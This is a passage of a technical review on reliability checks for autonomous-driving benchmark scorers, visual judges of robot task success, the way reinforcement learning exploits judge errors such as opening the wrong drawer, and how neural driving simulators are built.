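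Guo and colleagues recalculated the scores of candidate paths in 4,992 training scenes on a newer Intel processor and compared them with a published file. No scene matched completely. NumPy relies on a library called OpenBLAS, which chooses different routines for different processors. When they forced OpenBLAS to use the older processor's routine, 4,991 scenes matched. This is probably the same fault, though they did not test that directly.

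Guo and colleagues found that a user had reported a similar problem on the benchmark's public issue tracker in October 2024, well before the audit. The user's scores became normal on a different machine, and the user blamed the pseudoinverse.

At least some published results seem to come from unaffected set-ups. *EponaX* (2026) lists a human score of 97.9 on navtest, almost the same as the 98.0 that Wei and colleagues got from their diagnostic with replayed traffic. *DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists DiffusionDrive at 84.5, about 11 points above its score in the affected set-up. When Wei and colleagues rescored one planner's released plans for the two-stage test, they got 41.74 with newer libraries, matching the reported 41.7, but 0.0 in the affected set-up.

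The audit therefore does not justify discarding NAVSIM scores in general. Nobody knows how many are wrong, because papers rarely name the numerical libraries used. Wei and colleagues also did not check the rankings on the official two-stage leaderboard.

### Checks that would have caught it

A blind probe is a planner that lacks information it would need to drive well. If it beats planners that have this information, the score can't support claims about how those planners use it. Wei and colleagues recommend two blind probes, both simple programs that need no training. The first ignores other road users and the route, and the second ignores only other road users.

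A win for a blind probe does not reveal the cause, so the proposed audit continues with four more questions:

- Does the collision score change when the real positions of other road users should change it?
- How often does the human path fail each requirement, and how often does forgiveness turn a planner's failure into a pass?
- Are the estimated speeds physically possible, and does the simulated car stay near its plan?
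- Does the blind probe drop to last place when another solver, newer libraries or an independent calculation replaces the suspect part?

Wei and colleagues want researchers to publish the answers to the middle two questions, along with the blind probes' scores, their software versions and the underlying numerical library. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that researchers should also report the processor.

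An even simpler check is to score replayed human driving. Sound set-ups with replayed traffic give about 98, so a result of 74 should raise suspicion. Blind probes are still useful because a fault could leave the human score intact. But beating both probes is only a minimum requirement, and a planner that does so can still drive dangerously.

These checks may be useful beyond NAVSIM. The Autoware Foundation, which develops open-source driving software, includes the same forgiveness rule in its EPDMS documentation. Its scorer could fail in the same way, depending on how it simulates the human path.

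### Two versions of EPDMS

An unrelated bug makes older EPDMS results hard to compare with newer ones. In the earlier code, forgiving a violation changed the subscores but did not carry over correctly to the total, so a car could be excused for leaving its lane and still lose points for it. The correction is dated 29 September 2025 in *NAVSIM*'s change log.

The table shows three planners' navtest scores under both calculations. The figures for the first two come from Hong and colleagues, and those for GTRS-Dense come from Guo and colleagues, who scored the same plans with and without forgiveness in the total.

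| Planner | Earlier total | Corrected total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuture | 86.4 | 89.9 | 3.5 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 |
| GTRS-Dense | 86.6 | 90.0 | 3.5 |

The difference varies between planners, so adding a constant to old scores does not convert them. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, for example, DriveSuprim has only a score from before the correction, 83.1, and ReCogDrive has only a corrected one, 83.6. DriveSuprim would probably score higher than ReCogDrive if it were rescored. *Driving on Registers* avoids this problem by putting results from before the correction in a separate table. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) states that it uses the corrected scorer.

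### When the score is also the training reward

Researchers can correct a wrong test score by repairing the scoring program and running it again. But if they trained a policy on the faulty scores, repairing the program does not undo what the policy learned from them. For example, if someone trains a policy with GRPO in the affected NAVSIM set-up, nearly every plan in a group passes the three road and lane checks. Those checks then add almost nothing to the differences between rewards, so the policy gets hardly any signal to stay on the road.

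Forgiveness, which excuses a failure when the human driver failed the same requirement, can damage training even when the numerical calculation works. GTRS-Dense, like ZTRS, chooses from a fixed set of 16,384 paths, and it learns to predict each path's score. If the human driver fails a requirement in a training scene, the program that prepares the training labels marks every path in the set as passing it. In a test, the rule excuses only the path the policy chose.

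Guo and colleagues regenerated the labels without the forgiveness step and compared them with the released ones. Forgiveness had erased a distinction between good and bad paths in 10.9% of the training scenes, mostly in lane keeping. Where lane keeping was forgiven, a median of 14,391 of the 16,384 paths in a scene had failed before the rule marked them all as passing.

The human drivers' violations were usually mild. In scenes where some paths kept to the lane and others did not, the human path was a median of 1.4 metres from the centre of the lane at its furthest point, compared with 6.1 metres for the excused paths. Two thirds of the excused paths also left the drivable area, which still counted against them, so they were not treated as good driving overall in training.

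The gap appears in the trained planner, GTRS-Dense. In the median new scene where the human had failed lane keeping, it ranked a path that keeps to its lane above one that does not about 71% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. In similar scenes without forgiveness, the planner ranked the right path higher 98% of the time.

Guo and colleagues then briefly trained the released planner further, once with the released labels and once with the original ones, and repeated the comparison three times. Scored without forgiveness, in scenes where the human had failed a requirement, training with the original labels improved lane keeping by 2.5 to 3.5 points but lowered extended comfort by 6 to 8 points. Total EPDMS showed no clear difference.

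Removing forgiveness from training is therefore not an obvious improvement, at least by the benchmark's own measure. An intermediate option, which ignores a requirement in scenes where the human failed it, had smaller effects. It raised the lane-keeping score by about 0.3 points over all scenes and did not clearly change the total score.

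## Judging whether a robot has done its task

NAVSIM's scorer failed even though it had a labelled position for every object in the scene. A robot at a real workbench usually has no such labels, which makes it harder to satisfy the second premise of the safety argument, that the scorer identifies the outcome correctly. "Put the peg in the hole" is hard to score because success and failure can differ by a few millimetres in a spot the camera barely captures.

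### Positions, sensors and pictures

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a short program can check whether the peg is in the hole. For a hole 20 millimetres deep, the program might require the tip to be at least 19 millimetres below the rim. Like a collision flag, this reward is verifiable but covers only the simulated state, and a real peg might have jammed on the way in.

On a real robot, engineers can measure the outcome with sensors. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm put a lid on a pot. They counted an attempt as a success if the gripper came within 2.5 centimetres of a target point in each horizontal direction and within 3.5 centimetres in height. The arm already holds the lid at the start, so the gripper's position is a good substitute for the lid's unless the lid slips. Inserting a peg into a hole would need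 much finer tolerances, and perhaps a force sensor to detect the peg pressing on the rim. Such a check verifies only what the sensors measure, and someone has to design it for each new task.

A visual judge is a learned model that decides from images whether a robot has done its task, or how much of it. It is usually a vision-language model that receives the instruction and some video frames. It needs no sensors besides a camera and works on any task someone can describe in words, but its verdict is a learned reward, not a verifiable one. When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, for example, a peg that has stopped just short of the bottom may look the same as one that has reached it if the gripper hides the hole.

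### How often visual judges are right

Researchers already use judges' verdicts on robot attempts as rewards, training-data filters and test results, often without checking the judge on videos from other laboratories. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) collected 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of which used real robots, and kept their original success labels. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. The study gave 13 judges the recording and instruction for each attempt and asked whether the robot had succeeded.

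Each judge's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes it passes and the share of failures it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5, as does giving the same answer every time. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77 across the sources. On recordings of contact-heavy assembly, where a person steers a robot arm to fit parts into a standard task board, the judges averaged 0.52 and none scored above 0.60.

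The judges did much better on some other sources, with a top score of 0.95 on one. Navasardyan and colleagues think the evidence of failure is easier to recognize in those sources. A judge can usually tell when the robot has moved the wrong object, but not when the gripper has closed on nothing or a part is not fully seated. They base this explanation on reading a small share of the errors, not on a count.

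The stronger judges tended to mark attempts as successful when the evidence was unclear. Gemini 3 Flash passed 18 of 30 staged failures in a kitchen. In one case, the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model in the comparison, described an apple as clearly visible in a bowl, although the robot had dropped it on the way there. In another, one camera angle made some grapes look as if the gripper held them, and Gemma passed the attempt although two other views showed them on the table. More reasoning did not seem to help, since Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones.

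Five of the judges were specialists trained to detect robot failures. All five scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest, and each scored below the model it was built from, though two did so only slightly. One specialist, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of the attempts in that test were failures, so a program that rejected every attempt would have scored almost as well. On FailBench's sample from the same source, RoboFAC-7B rejected all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes.

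Video judges struggle partly because the detail that shows whether the robot succeeded fills only a small part of the picture. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the region that would best show the outcome, then ran the same model on video cropped to that region. Its average score rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as cropping corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors. The best score for assembly was only 0.65, from Gemma-4-31B with everything outside the region blacked out. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might show contact better than video does, but none of the judges used them.

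Newer models do better on some videos. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) tested judges in October 2026 on videos of a low-cost arm, the SO-101. GPT-6 Astra reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, and RoboJev, an open model that Chen had trained partly on that arm, reached 95.2%. FailBench's best score on a different sample from the same collection was 0.78. On videos from laboratories that RoboJev had not been trained on, the two models fell to 77.8% and 78.2%. Unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because GPT-6 Astra had no special training on the SO-101 and fell by about as much. The videos from the other laboratories may be harder to judge.

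Chen's test included two tasks that RoboJev had not seen in its robot training: unclipping a cable and putting a ring on a peg. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on these. Putting a ring on a peg resembles putting a peg in a hole, but the ring stays in view, so the result is weak evidence about tight assembly. The person labelling 200 videos that robot hobbyists and researchers had shared publicly could not clearly tell success from failure in 65 of them.

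### RoboReward and its graded scores

Recorded robot data consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a judge has few failures to learn from. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) made failures out of successes by keeping the video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is to clean the pot, and a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf. They also cut successful videos short, before the robot finished the task. Language models wrote the new instructions, and a vision-language model removed examples whose score did not fit the video. The training data also included real failures scored by people.

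RoboReward grades the final state from 1 to 5:

1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small but insufficient change towards the goal.
3. There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several requirements.
4. The result is nearly right and misses one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

The scale still leaves room for judgement. A peg resting in the mouth of the hole could get a 3 or a 4, depending on whether the grader counts reaching the bottom as a major requirement.

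Lee and colleagues chose to grade progress after comparing it with plain success on three simulated tasks. They trained models to predict one or the other from video, then used the predictions as rewards. Policies trained on predicted progress did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's true result, while those trained on predicted success did much worse. More accurate models also produced better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

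On 2,831 test examples that people had checked, the larger version of RoboReward was off by 0.67 points on average, the smallest error among 22 models. The model it started from was off by 0.89. Without the invented failures, the smaller version's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used the judge to train policies on a real arm. They compared the judge with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, and with a person who gave the rewards by hand. The table shows success rates over 20 trials, so small differences may be due to chance.

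| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The Google model made errors that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. It also gave full marks when the monkey was still hanging above the towel. When asked to describe the first video, it described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm pulling back. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model relies on how such a task usually goes instead of tracking what happened.

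RoboReward's success here is hard to reconcile with its average of 0.619 on FailBench, which was below the 0.675 of its base model. One reason may be that many of Lee and colleagues' test examples came from the same relabelling and clipping as the training data, although the tasks were different. The measures also differ, because average error gives partial credit for near misses, unlike a pass-or-fail verdict. Even on FailBench's sample of RoboReward's own test videos, the two models tied at 0.71.

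### False positives when most attempts fail

The policies that Lee and colleagues trained initially failed at least 90% of the time, which makes a judge's false positives especially important. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts and 5% succeed. A judge that is right 77% of the time, on successes and failures alike, passes about 39 of the 50 successes and about 219 of the 950 failures, so about 85% of the attempts it passes are failures. If half the attempts succeeded, only 23% of the attempts it passes would be failures.

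A policy that learns by copying the attempts a judge has passed would in this case copy mostly failures. In reinforcement learning, the same errors do less harm if they occur at random. Behaviour that succeeds with probability q earns an average reward of

0.77q + 0.23(1 − q) = 0.23 + 0.54q

which still rises with q. Training then has a weaker signal but still favours success.

In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by imitation, partly on videos generated by a learned simulator and marked as successes by a visual judge. They checked the judge on 40 hand-labelled attempts. When asked for a plain yes or no, it passed 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of its passes were wrong. They then counted an attempt as successful only if the judge gave the word "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced the false positives.

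A stricter threshold also misses more successes. The plain question had already missed 7 of 22, and raising the threshold can only increase that number. These misses are tolerable in *VLAW* because the simulator can easily generate more attempts, but they matter more when every attempt takes time on a real robot.

An earlier study, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), also found that false positives harm learning more than missed successes do. It proposes giving a reward only when confidence exceeds a high threshold, and only once, so that a policy cannot keep collecting reward for the same mistake.

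### The nut that never reached the peg

A judge's errors do the most damage when they consistently favour one kind of failure. Gumbsch and colleagues showed this with Assemble-Nut, a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up a nut and places it on a peg. They trained a policy only on the verdicts of Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose vision-language model. Over five training runs, the reward from the judge rose while true success, measured by the simulator's own check of whether the nut was on the peg, stayed at zero.

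The judge often declared success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Gumbsch and colleagues measured its errors on clips from three successful demonstrations, each running from the start of a demonstration to a different moment. With the plain instruction, the judge passed 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished and only 0.6% of those in which it was finished, so it was about nine times as likely to reward an unfinished task as a finished one. The reward was therefore mis-specified, and the policy could get more reward by stopping early than by finishing.

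Gumbsch and colleagues asked for a verdict at every time step to make the effect clear. This made the mistaken reward easier to exploit, because a policy could collect it many times in one attempt. In their main experiments, they asked for a verdict only once, at the end of each attempt.

### Rewording the instruction

The wording of an instruction can also change the verdict, even when the judge's weights are frozen. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, gave visual judges the same robot behaviour with differently worded descriptions of the same goal. Rewording could change the progress score substantially, and sometimes changed the verdict from failure to success. *GridWM-Judge* reports similar changes in simple grid worlds, where the order of the evidence and the way the scene is drawn also affect the verdict.

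Gumbsch and colleagues used this sensitivity to improve the judge. A second model sees a demonstration and some of the judge's mistakes, and proposes a new instruction. The program keeps the new wording if it raises this score on the demonstration clips:

score = (share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips passed)

The small weight makes avoiding false positives the priority. It also means an instruction that rejects everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so they ran the search ten times and kept the best result.

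On a task where the robot moves a can, the new wording cut false positives from 26.1% to zero, but the judge also passed fewer finished clips, down from 100% to 68.8%. On Assemble-Nut, the judge stopped passing unfinished clips but passed only 14.9% of finished ones. Even so, on Assemble-Nut and three other simulated tasks, policies trained with the reworded instructions did better than those trained with any other visual judge in the comparison. Policies trained with RoboReward, which had worked on a real arm, almost never succeeded on these tasks. On the real lid-and-pot task, policies trained with the reworded instruction did about as well as those trained on the gripper measurement.

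Some of the new instructions no longer describe the task. One version for closing a box requires the robot to have lifted the box off the table, which isn't part of the task. Another task's instruction calls a blue stick red. Gumbsch and colleagues explain that such wording can fit the model's perception better than an accurate description does. Policies trained with the odd box instruction did about as well as those trained with other versions. But unlike a depth of 19 millimetres, that instruction doesn't let a person work out which attempts should pass.

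## How training exploits a visual judge

Gumbsch and colleagues could see the failure on Assemble-Nut by comparing the judge's reward, which rose, with true success, which stayed at zero. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *SOLE-R1*, where they trained robots from random behaviour on 40 tasks, most of them simulated, with a visual judge as the only source of reward. When the judge was GPT-5 or a Gemini model, the policies that failed had mostly learned to raise the predicted progress without doing the task. Their own judge resisted this better, partly because they had trained it on imperfect attempts as well as expert ones.

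Measuring true success exposes this kind of failure, but it helps less when a policy gets better at its task while also learning an unwanted behavior. Developers usually trust a visual judge if it scores successes above failures and if true success rises when a policy trains on its scores. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that a judge can pass both checks while the robot learns to act on the wrong object.

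### Opening the wrong drawer

The judge in their main experiment was Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, *Robometer*, 2026), a model trained on over a million videos of robots and people. For each frame, it predicts how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. It also learned to pick the better of two videos, so its training data could include failed attempts that nobody had graded. According to Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*, it uses only video and text, without object positions or contact forces.

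Liang and colleagues had already seen RoboReward give its top score when a robot picked up the wrong object, and they trained Robometer to give zero progress to videos that belonged to a different instruction. In one of their tests on a real arm, training with Robometer raised success from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward.

Luo and colleagues asked a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. They counted an attempt as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 millimetres open, and as a wrong-object failure if it did not and the upper drawer moved more than 20 millimetres further out. They counted all remaining attempts as other failures, most of which achieved little. They classified attempts using the simulator's drawer positions, so the judge's errors could not affect the measurement.

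The policy was a diffusion policy, which produces a movement by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. After imitation training, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with PPO, using 5,040 attempts per run. Robometer received eight frames of each attempt, and the reward was the probability of success it gave at the last frame. In the control runs, the reward was the simulator's completion signal, which is how far the middle drawer was open divided by 54 millimetres, capped at 1. The table shows the change in percentage points over 512 test attempts per policy.

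| Training reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The last figure, +1.6, is within the margin of error. Luo and colleagues later added three runs each for Robometer and the completion signal, bringing each to eight. All eight Robometer runs raised wrong-object failures by at least 7.4 points, and none of the completion runs raised them by more than 4.1 points. The two groups ended about equally far from the starting policy, so the difference was not simply due to the Robometer runs changing the policy more. The result held for any upper-drawer threshold from 5 to 50 millimetres.

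Even the rise in success is less impressive than it looks, because in about half of the extra successes across the eight Robometer runs, the robot also pulled the upper drawer open by more than 20 millimetres. With the completion signal, it did so in about a quarter of the extra successes.

The published recipe did no better. It penalizes the policy for every time step and stops the attempt once Robometer's success probability passes 0.6. In a related set of drawer attempts, this threshold would have stopped 89% of the wrong-object failures but only 73% of the true successes.

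A second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, showed a smaller effect. Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, while a version of the completion signal raised success by 13.3 without increasing wrong-object failures. This policy is a less clean test because it had already trained on both judges. Luo and colleagues also compared the same test situations before and after training, and found that most new wrong-object failures came from situations where the policy had already failed in another way. Across five runs, 189 other failures and 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 302 other failures and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

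The effect also appeared on a real Franka arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulation. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies without further training, for 120 trials per condition. The wrong drawer was opened in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after training on Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the completion signal. The difference between the two trained groups was 14.2 points (95% interval about 4 to 25). Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the completion signal, though the Robometer rise could be due to chance.

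### How a good average hides the problem

Lee and colleagues found that more accurate judges produce better policies, so checking a judge's accuracy before training seems sensible. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the starting policy's 512 drawer attempts.

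Those attempts included 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures. Robometer's AUROC was 0.914 for successes against other failures, but only 0.539 for successes against wrong-object failures. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success. A test set full of attempts that barely touch a drawer is therefore a poor test of whether the judge can distinguish one drawer from another.

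Luo and colleagues rescored the same videos with different instructions to test what the judge's scores depend on. With "pick up the cup", almost every score fell to about 0.01, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction was to open the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top one averaged 0.60. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, by a smaller margin.

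This is surprising for a judge trained on mismatched instructions. A likely reason is that videos of different tasks usually differ in much more than which of two similar objects the robot moves. Luo and colleagues recommend training judges on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

### Why both outcomes grow

A wrong-object failure doesn't have to outscore a success to become more common. The distance penalty from GRPO shows why. Let π₀ be the starting policy, r(τ) the reward for rollout τ, and β the weight of the penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

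J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The best policy has an exact formula, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives for language models:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the three-step proof for whole rollouts.

1. Rearrange the formula to express the reward as r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z.
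2. Put this into J(π). The terms with π₀ cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).
3. The first term does not depend on π. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

Training with this penalty therefore multiplies each rollout's probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In a simplified example with β = 0.5, the starting policy succeeds in 17% of rollouts, acts on the wrong object in 14% and fails in some other way in 69%. All rollouts of the same kind get the same invented score.

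| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong object | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

Successes become twice as common, and wrong-object failures grow almost as fast, even though the judge correctly ranks them below successes. The other failures become less common. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all attempts. That overall average is 0.38 in the example. In the real drawer experiment it was 0.32, while successes averaged 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61.

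Optimising harder, by lowering β, does not necessarily help. At β = 0.05 the other failures disappear, but 23% of attempts still act on the wrong object. If the judge swaps the top two scores, giving wrong-object attempts 0.80 and successes 0.75, success still rises to 31% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.02, however, success falls to 9% and the other 91% of attempts act on the wrong object.

Luo and colleagues saw the same collapse in a simpler setup, where they froze the diffusion policy and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs. In one GRPO run on Robometer, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

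For the main drawer runs the formula is only an approximation, because training also creates behaviour that the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 starting attempts until their average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. The eight runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points, so the approximation correctly predicted that both would rise but underestimated the rise in wrong-object failures.

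The same selection can happen without any training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a corresponding condition for language models and treats picking the highest-scoring of N samples as another way of shifting behaviour towards high scores. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on robot tasks with safety rules, such as keeping clear of a simulated human hand. A frozen policy proposed N short movements, a program scored each one in a deliberately inaccurate simulator, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one.

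Over 60 cases, going from 1 to 75 candidates still raised safe completions slightly, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% when the simulator had no errors. On some tasks, which Khattar and colleagues chose to show the effect, more candidates lowered the success rate. When the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 centimetres, a robot handing over a soda completed the task in 5 of 10 attempts with 5 candidates, but in only 1 of 10 with 75. A larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one that the scorer badly overrates.

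### A prediction made before training

The reweighting rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so it can be tested before training. Luo and colleagues tested it on a second simulated task, in which the robot must stack a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stands nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube mainly by its position. Decoy stacks therefore replace target stacks rather than failed attempts, and should become more common only if they score higher than target stacks.

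When both cubes were nearly the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. With a blue decoy, the cube's colour affected the score more than its position did. These results led to a different prediction for each of the three arrangements of the cubes.

| Arrangement | Predicted change in decoy stacks | Before and after training |
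|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the position Robometer favours | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in that position, near-red decoy in the other | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Decoy in the favoured position, near-red in half the attempts and blue in the rest | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the third arrangement, the policy chose one position for both decoys, and the low scores for blue stacks outweighed Robometer's preference. Training on the simulator's record of true success eliminated decoy stacks in every arrangement.

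In the second arrangement, training on Robometer raised success to 88%, so a laboratory that tested only this arrangement would have had no reason to doubt the judge. With just the two cubes swapped, the same reward trained the robot to stack the decoy.

Luo and colleagues turned the rule into a check that developers can run before training:

1. Run the starting policy once on the test situations.
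2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they compete with. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, at most about a tenth of a training run. A simulator can supply the labels, and on a real robot a person can label the attempts by watching the videos. On the Franka arm, Robometer gave the starting policy's wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 over all trials, so the check would have detected the problem there too.

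The prediction was correct in all nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward that Luo and colleagues tried, and they made seven of the nine predictions before training. This is weaker evidence than nine independent tests, because the combinations share two tasks. The fourth step also takes some judgement. In the second stacking arrangement, someone first has to notice that the policy is choosing between two cubes. Decoy stacks averaged about 0.52 and all attempts 0.34, so comparing decoy stacks with all attempts would have wrongly predicted an increase.

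### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, training more gently only delays it. With the second drawer policy, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 points after ten rounds of training and kept rising at every later measurement. Replacing Robometer with a small classifier trained on 384 labelled attempts worked, but it requires a source of labels.

Luo and colleagues propose a fix that needs no outcome labels. An attempt that moves the wrong object gets a high score because the video shows an object moving in the right way, so they remove that movement before the judge scores the attempt.

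1. After each simulated attempt, copy the simulator's state at each of the eight frames.
2. Put every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting position, and leave the robot and the named objects where they were.
3. Render the frames again and give them to the same judge with the same instruction.

In the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27. Successes still averaged 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as with the completion signal. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused problems, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

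Two control experiments show that the benefit comes from putting the objects back. When Luo and colleagues rendered the frames again without moving anything, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks. They also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object had moved by more than a millimetre. In the drawer task, the starting policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, so nearly all of them would earn no reward under this rule. Training with the rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

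This evidence comes from two simulated tasks, and the real-robot trials covered only the drawer. Each policy was also trained for a single task, so the effect may differ in size for VLA models that follow many instructions. Liang and colleagues report that such a model learned to avoid moving the wrong object when trained with Robometer in their own test. That result is compatible with the rule, because the outcome depends on how the judge scores a particular policy's mistakes in a particular scene.

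The repair also requires a simulator that can reset individual objects, and an instruction that makes clear which ones to reset. "Open the middle drawer" is clear enough, but "tidy the table" is not. Some tasks also require the robot to move an object the instruction doesn't name, such as a box that blocks the way, and putting the box back could produce a picture in which the arm passes through it. The reset also hides damage the robot does. If the robot knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the new frames show the glass standing, so the judge cannot penalise the accident.

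## How neural simulators are built

The third premise of the safety argument is that the simulated street behaves like a real one. If it doesn't, even a flawless scorer gives a misleading number. Older driving simulators such as CARLA draw their streets from 3D models made by artists. A neural simulator uses a neural model to produce the sensor images, the behaviour of other road users, or both. Developers create the images mainly by reconstructing a recorded scene in 3D or by training a model to generate video.

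### The closed loop, step by step

Suppose a policy is approaching the pedestrian crossing at 40 km/h in a simulator. The simulator repeats five steps:

1. Observation. The policy receives the current camera images, and sometimes lidar data, which are distances measured with laser pulses.
2. Action. The policy returns a planned path, or commands for steering, throttle and brake.
3. Vehicle motion. A model of the car's dynamics calculates how the car moves.
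4. Other road users. A traffic model moves the pedestrian and the other vehicles, or they repeat their recorded movements.
5. Next observation. The simulator produces the images that the cameras would record from the car's new position.

Both kinds of neural simulator use a neural model for step 5, and some systems also use one for step 4. A separate vehicle model usually still handles step 3.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source simulator, runs the renderer, the policy and the physics as separate programs that exchange messages. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) replaced AlpaSim's usual renderer, NuRec, with a model that generates video, and left the traffic and physics programs unchanged.

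This separation makes it easy to change the look of the world without changing its physics. If an engineer prompts the video model for heavy rain, the road looks wet, but the car still brakes as it would on dry asphalt unless someone also lowers the tire grip in the vehicle model.

### Rebuilding a recorded street from coloured blobs

A reconstruction simulator starts from a recorded drive. The usual technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Each blob has a position, an orientation, a size along three axes, an opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. Its density is highest at the centre μ and fades outwards:

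G(x) = exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where the matrix Σ holds the blob's size and orientation.

To colour a pixel, the renderer works through the blobs along the line of sight from front to back. Blob i adds its colour with the weight

wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where αᵢ is its opacity along that line. If three blobs have opacities of 0.6, 0.5 and 1, their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

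*Apollo World* (Baidu World Model Team, 2026) describes how to fit the blobs to a recording. The program places the first blobs at points that the lidar measured and colours them from the nearest camera image. It then renders the scene from the recorded camera positions, compares the results with the real images and lidar data, and adjusts every blob to reduce the difference. The team evaluated its scenes after 30,000 rounds of this process. Each vehicle has its own group of blobs that moves with the vehicle's box, so engineers can later move the vehicle elsewhere. A pedestrian's blobs are attached to a jointed model of the body, so the legs can move.

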